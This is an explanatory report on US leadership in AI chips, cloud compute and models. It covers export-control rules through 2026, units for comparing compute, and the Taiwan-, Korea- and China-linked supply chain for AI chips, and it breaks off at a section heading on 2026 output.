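# The American lead in AI chips, cloud computing and frontier models: how it is measured and whether it gives lasting leverage

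## What computing power, AI chips and clouds are, and what counts as leverage

American companies design most of the chips on which artificial intelligence (AI) runs, own most of the data centres that house them, and train most of the strongest AI models. Since October 2022 the US government has also used the chips as a policy tool, by requiring licences to sell the most advanced ones to China, the only other country with a full AI industry of its own. Officials, companies and researchers disagree about how much this achieves, partly because they use the word "lead" for several different things.

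### Compute, chips, training and inference

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts until the outputs become useful. Building one takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as well as skilled people to work on all three. Compute means the arithmetic operations used to train or run a model or, more loosely, the stock of chips that can perform them.

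Governments care about compute in particular because it is the one physical ingredient of AI. Anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can make another, but a chip can be in only one place at a time, and its maker can refuse to ship it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through compute on this difference. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can exclude a buyer, outsiders can count the chips, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of production. The paper also acknowledges that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, that some dangerous specialised systems need little compute, and that its focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-hungry branch of AI, biases the analysis towards finding compute important.

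An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. A laptop's central processor works through varied instructions quickly, a few at a time. A neural network mostly repeats the same multiplication and addition across enormous tables of numbers, and a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units is far better at that. Graphics processors (GPUs), originally built to work out the pixels of an image side by side, suited this work, and researchers took them up for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs descend from these, and Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work. AI chips also need a fast supply of data, because they sit idle while they wait for it. They therefore have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the processor, and fast links that let thousands of chips work on one model.

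Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training builds the model. The network makes a prediction, the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters, and the cycle repeats for weeks or months on thousands of closely linked chips. Inference runs the finished model for users. A single answer takes very little computation by comparison, but many copies of the model run at once, for as long as anyone uses the product. A developer short of chips may therefore be able to train a strong model but not serve it to many customers. An attempt to hold a competitor back through a chip shortage can limit one stage and not the other.

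### One model from chip design to product

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is now an old model, but its steps from chip to customer are well known and have not changed much for newer models.

Nvidia, in California, designed the system's GPU, the A100. Nvidia has no chip factories, so TSMC in Taiwan made the processors, using machines from ASML of the Netherlands and other toolmakers. The memory came from South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are the main producers. Microsoft bought tens of thousands of the finished chips and wired them together in data centres, including a site in Iowa. OpenAI rented the system through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and trained GPT-4 on it. Azure then ran the copies of the model that answered users of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Other companies could also use GPT-4 in their own products, paying OpenAI by the amount of text processed.

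American firms work at both ends of this chain, designing chips and running data centres, but the middle is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Even Google, which designs its own chips and trains its Gemini models on them in its own data centres, relies on outside factories to make the chips. An American decision to withhold chips works only as long as those foreign suppliers either comply or have no way to bypass it through their own sales.

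### Why most developers rent

A cloud company owns computers and rents out time on them over a network. Most AI developers rent, partly because buying their own computers is so expensive. According to Reuters figures cited by the Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of export controls, one project in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance involved about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and more than $2.5 billion, or roughly $70,000 per chip. Few young companies can raise billions of dollars before they have a product to sell.

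A developer's demand for chips is also uneven. A training run may need every available chip for three months, and then the developer may need hardly any. A cloud company can rent the idle chips to other customers, which a lone owner cannot do. The cloud company also already has the building and the electricity connection, which can take years to get, and it bears much of the loss when a new generation of chips makes the old one less attractive. It charges a margin in return, so renting tends to cost more over a chip's life. Developers that are sure they will use their chips around the clock therefore have good reason to own them, and some of the largest developers own theirs.

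Ownership of AI computing power has become very concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that five "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The figure includes chips that these companies keep for their own models, so it overstates how much is for rent. But a developer without its own data centre still has few large providers to choose from, all of them subject to American law.

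Renting also lets customers use chips located in another country. A Chinese company that is barred from importing a B200 can still rent one in Malaysia and use it remotely. American regulators took some years to act on this.

### A lead is not yet leverage

A lead is a measured advantage over a competitor, such as more chips, more computing capacity or better models. Leverage is the ability to change what others do by granting, withholding or setting conditions on something they need. The market for chipmaking machines shows why a lead shouldn't be mistaken for leverage.

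The United States has the largest share of that market. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, puts it at 41 per cent of the value added in 2024, against 24 per cent each for Europe and Japan. If Washington alone banned the sale of a certain etching machine to a Chinese factory, and Tokyo Electron of Japan made a suitable alternative, the factory would buy that and carry on as before. The American seller would lose an order, and the 41 per cent share would give Washington no leverage over the factory's supply of that machine.

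China's import figures are at least consistent with this. The Internet Governance Project reports that the American share of China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell from 23 to 9 per cent over ten years. Total imports grew almost fivefold to a record $51.1 billion, with Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore supplying most of the increase. American sales still roughly doubled in dollars, and some of the machines imported from Singapore were made in American companies' factories there. The decade also began well before the current controls. The figures cannot prove that China switched suppliers because of American rules, but they do show that it has suppliers outside the United States.

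A country has more leverage when it is home to the only seller. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, so if the Dutch refuse to sell one, the buyer can get nothing comparable elsewhere. Countries with competing sellers can also gain leverage by acting together, though any of them can weaken it. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking tools, which is why Washington has worked since 2022 to bring the Dutch and Japanese governments into its restrictions.

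In the American case, Nvidia has the chips, but the government has the power to withhold them because it issues the licences. A company earns from its lead by selling, whereas a government that wants to use the lead as a threat has to be willing to stop the sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) recalls that Jensen Huang, while he was still Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would do the United States a disservice. Officials who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories compute thought the opposite.

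How large the American lead is, what it can make others do and how long that leverage lasts are three separate questions. Even the size of the lead depends on whether one counts who designed the chips or where they went. American firms had designed the chips behind 96 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to figures American Action Forum takes from Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

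### American chip-export rules since October 2022

The United States exerts its leverage mainly through export licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence, for which destinations, and how it will treat applications. It handles some applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses them by default, and others through "case-by-case review", with no default outcome.

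Most of the rules below exist because the previous one left a gap. The October 2022 thresholds relied heavily on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds this easy to get around because makers could understate the speed or adjust it after the sale, and buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The Republic of Agora (2025) recounts that Nvidia went on supplying China with slightly slower chips that BIS itself considered nearly as good for training. The second round of rules followed within about a year.

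- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.
- 17 October 2023: A second round covers many more chips and machines.
- 4 April 2024: BIS publishes clarifications to both rounds, which Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* summarises.
- 2 December 2024: BIS restricts HBM and adds 140 companies to its Entity List of restricted buyers, a package that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes.
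- 15 January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule sets out licences and quotas for chip exports worldwide, two days after the announcement that FDD's *‘Safeguard the Most Advanced AI Technology’* (2025) covers.
- 16 January 2025: The Foundry Due Diligence Rule makes chip factories check whom they are producing advanced chips for.
- April 2025: The government halts sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, and relents three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
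- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 30 September 2025: The Affiliates Rule extends restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates; BIS suspends it that November.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS guidance confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is based, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports.
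- 19 November 2026: BIS extends licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

As of early December 2026, the worldwide framework is gone, but the China-specific controls remain and are broader than in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

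The United States still permits Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow the sales in exchange for a 25 per cent share, but the permission is narrower than the headlines suggested. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the chips must first pass independent testing in the United States, and that shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. Few H200s ever reached China, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it would stop selling them there.

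The November 2026 rule is the largest change in some time, because it covers companies that rent computing power as well as those that buy chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shopper or social-media user sees next. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,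 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but sales to American-owned companies there don't need one if the exporter reports them.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would exceed it roughly a hundred times over, and whether they need a licence may depend on how many of them are used to recommend videos. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The threshold could still change, because the rule is interim and open to comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule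 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold, and the way BIS adds up linked sites to reach it, as points for the industry to contest.

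## The units used to compare AI chips and computing capacity

A data centre reaches the threshold in the November 2026 rule with about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or about 220 of its newer B300s. A chip count would make the H100 site look more than three times as large as the B300 site. The choice of unit can also change the measured gap between American and Chinese computing capacity severalfold.

### Chips and peak speed

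Counting chips requires the fewest technical assumptions, but it treats powerful and weak chips as equal. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but expects those chips to provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power in total. Even "one chip" is ambiguous, because a modern AI processor often consists of two or more pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting pieces of silicon, and a year later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages.

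Peak speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip would complete each second if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. The usual unit is the teraFLOP/s, a trillion operations per second. Peak speed depends on the length of the numbers being processed. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so AI chips can use numbers 16, 8 or even 4 bits long, where scientific computing typically uses 64, and they process shorter numbers faster. *Chip Specifications*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 at 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers. Comparing one chip's 4-bit speed with another's 8-bit speed overstates the first chip's relative speed by a factor of about two. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, often twice as high, which apply only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation. The figures below are all "dense"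 speeds, which don't assume this shortcut.

### H100-equivalents and the export-rule score

The H100-equivalent (H100e) puts different chips on one scale:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s)

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at 1,000 teraFLOP/s, counts as about half an H100 equivalent (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one, so a million Trainium2 chips equal roughly 670,000 H100e.

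Most of the inputs to the formula are estimates. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that most chip companies don't disclose how many chips they sell. For AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival, the paper divides estimated revenue by estimated prices. AMD earned a little over $5 billion from AI chips in 2024. If all of those chips had been its MI300X model, that revenue would imply sales of about 500,000 chips at $10,000 each, or 333,000 at $15,000 each.

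Both the number of Huawei's chips and their speeds are uncertain. Published 16-bit figures for the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 teraFLOP/s. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the later 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is double the 16-bit figure. Their best guess of 600,000 910Cs in 2025, at about 1,550 teraFLOP/s each, is equivalent to about 470,000 H100e. Including older chips, their model's estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range reflects uncertainty about how many chips Huawei made and how fast they are on paper, but not about how well they work.

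Total processing performance (TPP), the score used in the US export rules, is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, using whichever format gives the highest result. For the H100, that is the 8-bit format, which gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 16-bit format gives almost the same result (989 × 16) because halving the length of the numbers doubles the H100's speed. A chipmaker usually can't change a chip's score much by choosing another format.

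The B300 is an exception. Nvidia gave it extra 4-bit hardware, so its export-control score is 13,500 × 4, or 54,000, which is 3.4 times the H100's. Its 8-bit speed, which analysts use to count H100e, is only about 2.5 times the H100's.

Neither unit measures memory, the links between chips, or software. Nvidia's H20, an earlier chip for China, had about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, which made it good for serving models but poor for training them. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales caps memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

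### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. It matters because a model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters again for every token.

An H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each must read all 70 gigabytes to produce one token for a single user. It reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so that user gets at most about 48 tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, and the H100 could do that arithmetic some 14,000 times a second. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. But the chip must also read each conversation's stored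 data separately, so memory speed becomes the limit again when conversations are long.

In a roofline analysis, engineers compare the number of operations a task needs per byte of data with the number a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte, which is about 590 for the H100. If the task needs fewer, performance is limited by how fast the chip can read memory, and if it needs more, by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends roofline analysis, alongside tests on real models, for judging how well a chip suits a workload.

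An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100e, although its memory bandwidth is 43 per cent higher. The choice of measure matters more in comparisons with Huawei. On Epoch AI's estimates, if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, Nvidia's 2026 output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's by arithmetic but 71 times by bandwidth. Bandwidth can also mislead, since a chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic would score well but train models slowly.

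### Megawatts and dollars

Electricity is a useful measure because outsiders can observe a data centre's grid connection, transformers and cooling equipment. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts one stock of chips at more than 15 million H100e, drawing more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 1,500 H100e per megawatt.

The ratio doesn't hold for long. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell, so one site can have several times the computing capacity of another with the same power supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* accounts for this in its estimate of OpenAI's capacity by assuming that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold that year. That is reasonable for a company that mostly rents Nvidia chips. Comparing countries in megawatts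 overstates the computing capacity of one with plenty of electricity and less efficient chips, such as China.

Dollars are the easiest unit to find because company accounts report spending, but the performance a dollar buys keeps changing. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose about 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Growth was about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 per cent a year as Blackwell chips arrived. Prices also include the seller's profit, so a ranking of companies by chip spending partly reflects how much margin each pays to Nvidia. According to You and colleagues, a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $6,000 per H100e, while Nvidia's customers pay more than $20,000 for an H100.

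### Huawei's Ascend 950DT against Nvidia's B300

The 950DT is the faster-memory version of Huawei's 2026 flagship, which makes it the closest Chinese counterpart to the B300. Epoch AI compares the two chips on peak 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth, then divides each measure by price.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | B300 | Nvidia's advantage | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 2,000 teraFLOP/s | 13,500 teraFLOP/s | 6.75× | Reading long prompts, when chips are scarce |
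| Arithmetic per dollar | 0.10 teraFLOP/s | 0.34 teraFLOP/s | 3.4× | Reading long prompts, when money is scarce |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2× | Writing answers, when chips are scarce |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | None | Writing answers, when money is scarce |

The per-dollar rows use prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. For arithmetic, the B300 gets 0.34 (13,500 ÷ 40,000) and the 950DT gets 0.10 (2,000 ÷ 20,000). For bandwidth, both get 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar (8,000 ÷ 40,000 and 4,000 ÷ 20,000).

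Peak speed and memory bandwidth matter at different stages of answering a user. In the first stage, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. It handles many tokens together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each parameter it fetches from memory, and peak speed is the better guide. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer token by token, and bandwidth is usually the better guide. Huawei's product line follows this division. The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but slower memory, and Huawei sells it for prefill.

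Training is closer to prefill, since it also processes many tokens at once. But developers do much of it with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the 4-bit figure slightly overstates the gap. At 8 bits, the B300's advantage is about five to one.

The tie in bandwidth per dollar is the least certain result in the table, because the 950DT has no authoritative price and Epoch AI assumed the $20,000 figure. At $15,000 Huawei would lead by a third, and at $30,000 Nvidia would lead by half. The tie matters most to a buyer in a third country who can choose between the two. It is a poor guide to how much computing capacity China can build, because China is short of the memory itself, and spending more does not quickly produce more of it.

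### Why delivered performance falls short of the peak

The table lists specifications, but the performance a customer gets depends heavily on software, which has to divide the work among chips and keep them all supplied with data. In SemiAnalysis measurements cited by Epoch AI, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s serving each user at about 35 tokens a second produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one widely used serving program and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference on identical hardware is about as large as the gap between the B300 and the 950DT in specified 8-bit performance.

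Huawei's CANN software, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips. So the performance gap in practice today is probably wider than the chips' specifications indicate. It could narrow without any change to the chips if Chinese developers use Ascends more and Huawei fixes the problems they find.

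Networks are another source of loss. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 gigabytes a second to chips outside the rack. Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in one system. It advertises two terabytes a second per chip, but Epoch AI thinks this probably counts both directions, which would mean each chip can send about one terabyte a second into the network. Data for a distant chip then passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures that would show how much of the speed remains between distant chips.

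Even a measured result depends on how long users will wait. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published for the same class of Nvidia Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests running at once, total output was almost 49,000 tokens a second, or about 32 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, total output was only 804 tokens a second, but each user got 161 and almost always waited less than a fifth of a second for the first token. A company selling an interactive product can't operate at the first setting, so the 49,000 figure overstates the capacity it has to sell.

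Finally, some chips that have been sold are not yet running, because buyers need time to install them and buildings and power connections often come late. Totals built from sales figures count these chips as if they were running. The error can be large when the stock is growing fast, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute, measured in H100e, tripled in 2025. If it grew at a steady rate and every chip took three months to install, nearly a quarter of the computing power sold by the end of that year would not yet have been running.

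### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which is meant to correct some of these faults. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) writes that the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. It estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could do and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents (the GB300 is the rack version of the B300). The workload is agentic, meaning that the model carries out a long task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and has to keep a large amount of earlier text in memory.

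A GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but, by the index, about 25 times its capacity for agentic work. A hundred H100s are therefore equivalent to 40 GB300s by 8-bit speed but only four by the index. Much of the difference probably comes from how many chips are linked together. Eight linked H100s have 0.64 terabytes of memory in total, and a large model leaves little of that for users' long conversations. A group of 72 linked GB300s has around 19 terabytes. Nexithon Technologies reports that the same Blackwell Ultra silicon has about 1.9 times as much capacity per chip in groups of 72 as in groups of eight, which isolates part of this effect.

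In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with data on chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Measuring only in H100e would have missed nearly half of the growth in capacity to run agents, because new chips improved in other ways besides arithmetic speed.

However, the index is a model that covers one type of work, and it isn't a guide to training. Not all agents resemble the one it assumes, either. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the arithmetic an agent needs per unit of memory bandwidth, and per unit of memory capacity, varies substantially with the task and the model's design. SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark instead runs agentic coding traffic on real machines. Measured benchmarks can also be misleading. In *About InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis criticizes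 companies for often submitting software that is tuned for a test and that no customer would run.

AgentX results also show that a ranking can depend on what the buyer wants. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in one result, Amazon's Trainium3 led the GB300 by 4 per cent and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, but the GB300 started its answers sooner.

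H100e understates the American lead over China in some ways and overstates it in others. It undervalues Nvidia's newest racks, most of which are outside China, and so understates the lead in running agents. It also undervalues Ascend chips' memory bandwidth, which overstates the lead, but it does not account for Huawei's weaker software, which understates it. A gap of 25 to one in H100e therefore does not necessarily mean 25 times as many useful answers. H100e is still the most practical unit for national totals, because analysts can calculate it from public specifications for almost any chip.

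### Rankings that put China in front

A Chinese system heads the June 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. This is an achievement in scientific computing but very weak evidence of AI capacity. The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, a precision that climate and physics simulations need but neural networks don't. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit hardware from the B300 to make room for 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 therefore does 64-bit work at about a fiftieth of the H100's speed, and a company that replaced its H100s with B300s would score lower on the TOP500.

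The list also includes only machines whose owners choose to enter them, and most owners of large AI data centres don't. A count of AI chips puts a different site first. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in the world. It puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

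China's official totals of national computing power are confusing for a different reason. The government adds together ordinary servers, supercomputers and AI systems, and reports the sum in exaFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. An October 2023 plan set a target of 300 exaFLOPS by 2025, with AI computing making up 35 per cent. The other 65 per cent would have come from computers of little use for large AI models.

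News reports often quote such totals without the number format, which makes them almost impossible to interpret. Three hundred exaFLOPS equals the peak speed of about 150,000 H100s if the operations are 8-bit, 300,000 if they are 16-bit, and 4.5 million if they are ordinary 32-bit operations. Epoch AI's world total of 15 million H100e is about 30,000 exaFLOPS in 8-bit operations. China's share would look far too small if a Chinese total in 32-bit operations were compared with that figure, and far too large if the same total were compared with a count of American AI chips in 64-bit operations.

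## Who makes AI chips, and which suppliers each side depends on

The American companies that design AI chips rely on manufacturers and toolmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. American and allied rules bar many of those suppliers from doing the same work for Huawei, so Huawei is trying to build a Chinese version of the whole supply chain.

Suppliers often have factories outside their home countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. It links Swiss companies to nine of them but production in Switzerland to only one. It links Vietnamese companies to one element and production in Vietnam to four. Both a supplier's nationality and the location of its factories affect what a government can do. American export rules bind Micron, an American memory maker, wherever it produces, but a blockade of Taiwan would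 cut off all factories there, including Micron's.

### From design to logic

The table gives the leading companies at each step, with the country of their headquarters, and their main Chinese counterparts.

| Step | Leading companies | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types | No commercial seller of advanced machines |
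| Logic fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | Huawei, Inspur |

Designing an AI chip takes thousands of engineers but no factory. Huawei is also good at design, but it has trouble getting its chips made.

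A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory later cuts into chips. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the best machines of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) type. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss of Germany and many of its light sources from its own subsidiary in California. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the wafer.

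SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, must make chips without EUV, so it exposes the same layer several times with DUV machines, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre generation until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. China has invested more than $150 billion in semiconductors since 2015, but Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) finds that the country's success has come mostly in lower-value steps such as assembly and packaging.

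The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, the silicon that does the arithmetic. Taiwan's share of production depends on which chips are counted. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) gives Taiwan more than 78 per cent of the foundry market, which covers all chips made to other companies' designs. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) cites American government research that puts Taiwan at 92 per cent of capacity for the most complex logic chips, with the United States at zero in 2022. TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) projects an American share of nearly 30 per cent by 2032 if companies build everything they have announced.

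American designers want more chips than TSMC can supply. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei: "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." Chipmakers hesitate to expand because factories are expensive and slow to build, and past booms left them with idle ones. So how fast American computing capacity grows depends partly on how much risk TSMC, a Taiwanese company, will take in building new factories.

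Until recently Huawei depended on TSMC as well. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got round American rules in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei over 2023 and 2024. Each 910C contains two dies, so that would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips if every die worked.

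### Why large dies yield fewer good chips

Many dies don't work. Even a very clean factory leaves tiny defects scattered across each wafer, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If the defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area.

Epoch AI's example starts with Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of these dies are good, the defect density D is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Dies of 800 square millimetres from the same factory would then average 2.08 defects each, and only 12 per cent (e^−2.08) would have none.

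The same effect of die size on yield probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has lower peak computing performance than its 2025 chip, the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the Kirin example, the smaller dies would raise yield from 18 to 35 per cent. Each wafer would then provide about twice as much working silicon, although each chip would contain less of it. McGuire takes the weaker chip as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to replace TSMC's dies, which is consistent with this explanation because a less mature process has more defects.

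Real yields are higher than the formula implies, because designers include spare circuits and a company can sell a die with its faulty parts switched off. But SMIC is still at a disadvantage, because its larger transistors push Huawei towards larger dies.

### Memory, packaging and assembly

An HBM stack consists of eight or more memory dies with thousands of vertical wires running through them. One bad die or joint can spoil the stack. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market survey, puts SK Hynix and Samsung's combined share of HBM at about 88 per cent. Micron makes most of the rest.

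By the time the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, Chinese companies had already bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC have begun to produce HBM, but Chinese HBM is about two generations behind. Nvidia is short of memory too. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia takes 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026, and reports that the company is cutting the memory in next year's flagship because of cost and scarcity.

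Packaging joins the logic and memory chips. A lithography machine can expose only about 850 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of a single die. Designers therefore put several dies side by side on a base layer with very dense wiring. TSMC plans packages 5.5 times that area in 2026 and 14 times in 2028. The United States has less than 3 per cent of the world's capacity for assembly, testing and packaging by revenue, according to ITIF, while China had 27 per cent of the facilities in 2021. Most of the Chinese facilities handle simpler chips than Nvidia's, but they have given Chinese companies decades of packaging experience.

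At the last step, mainly Taiwanese companies build the packaged chips into servers, and here American companies depend on China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) finds that China makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, which chips are mounted on. The Commission, which advises Congress, thinks that losing this supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. Earlier in the supply chain, more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originates in China, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026). Losing even that share could stop production, because a factory needs all of its ingredients. China also holds about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas,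 No Chips* (2026) considers American self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends stockpiles and approved second suppliers instead.

### Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026

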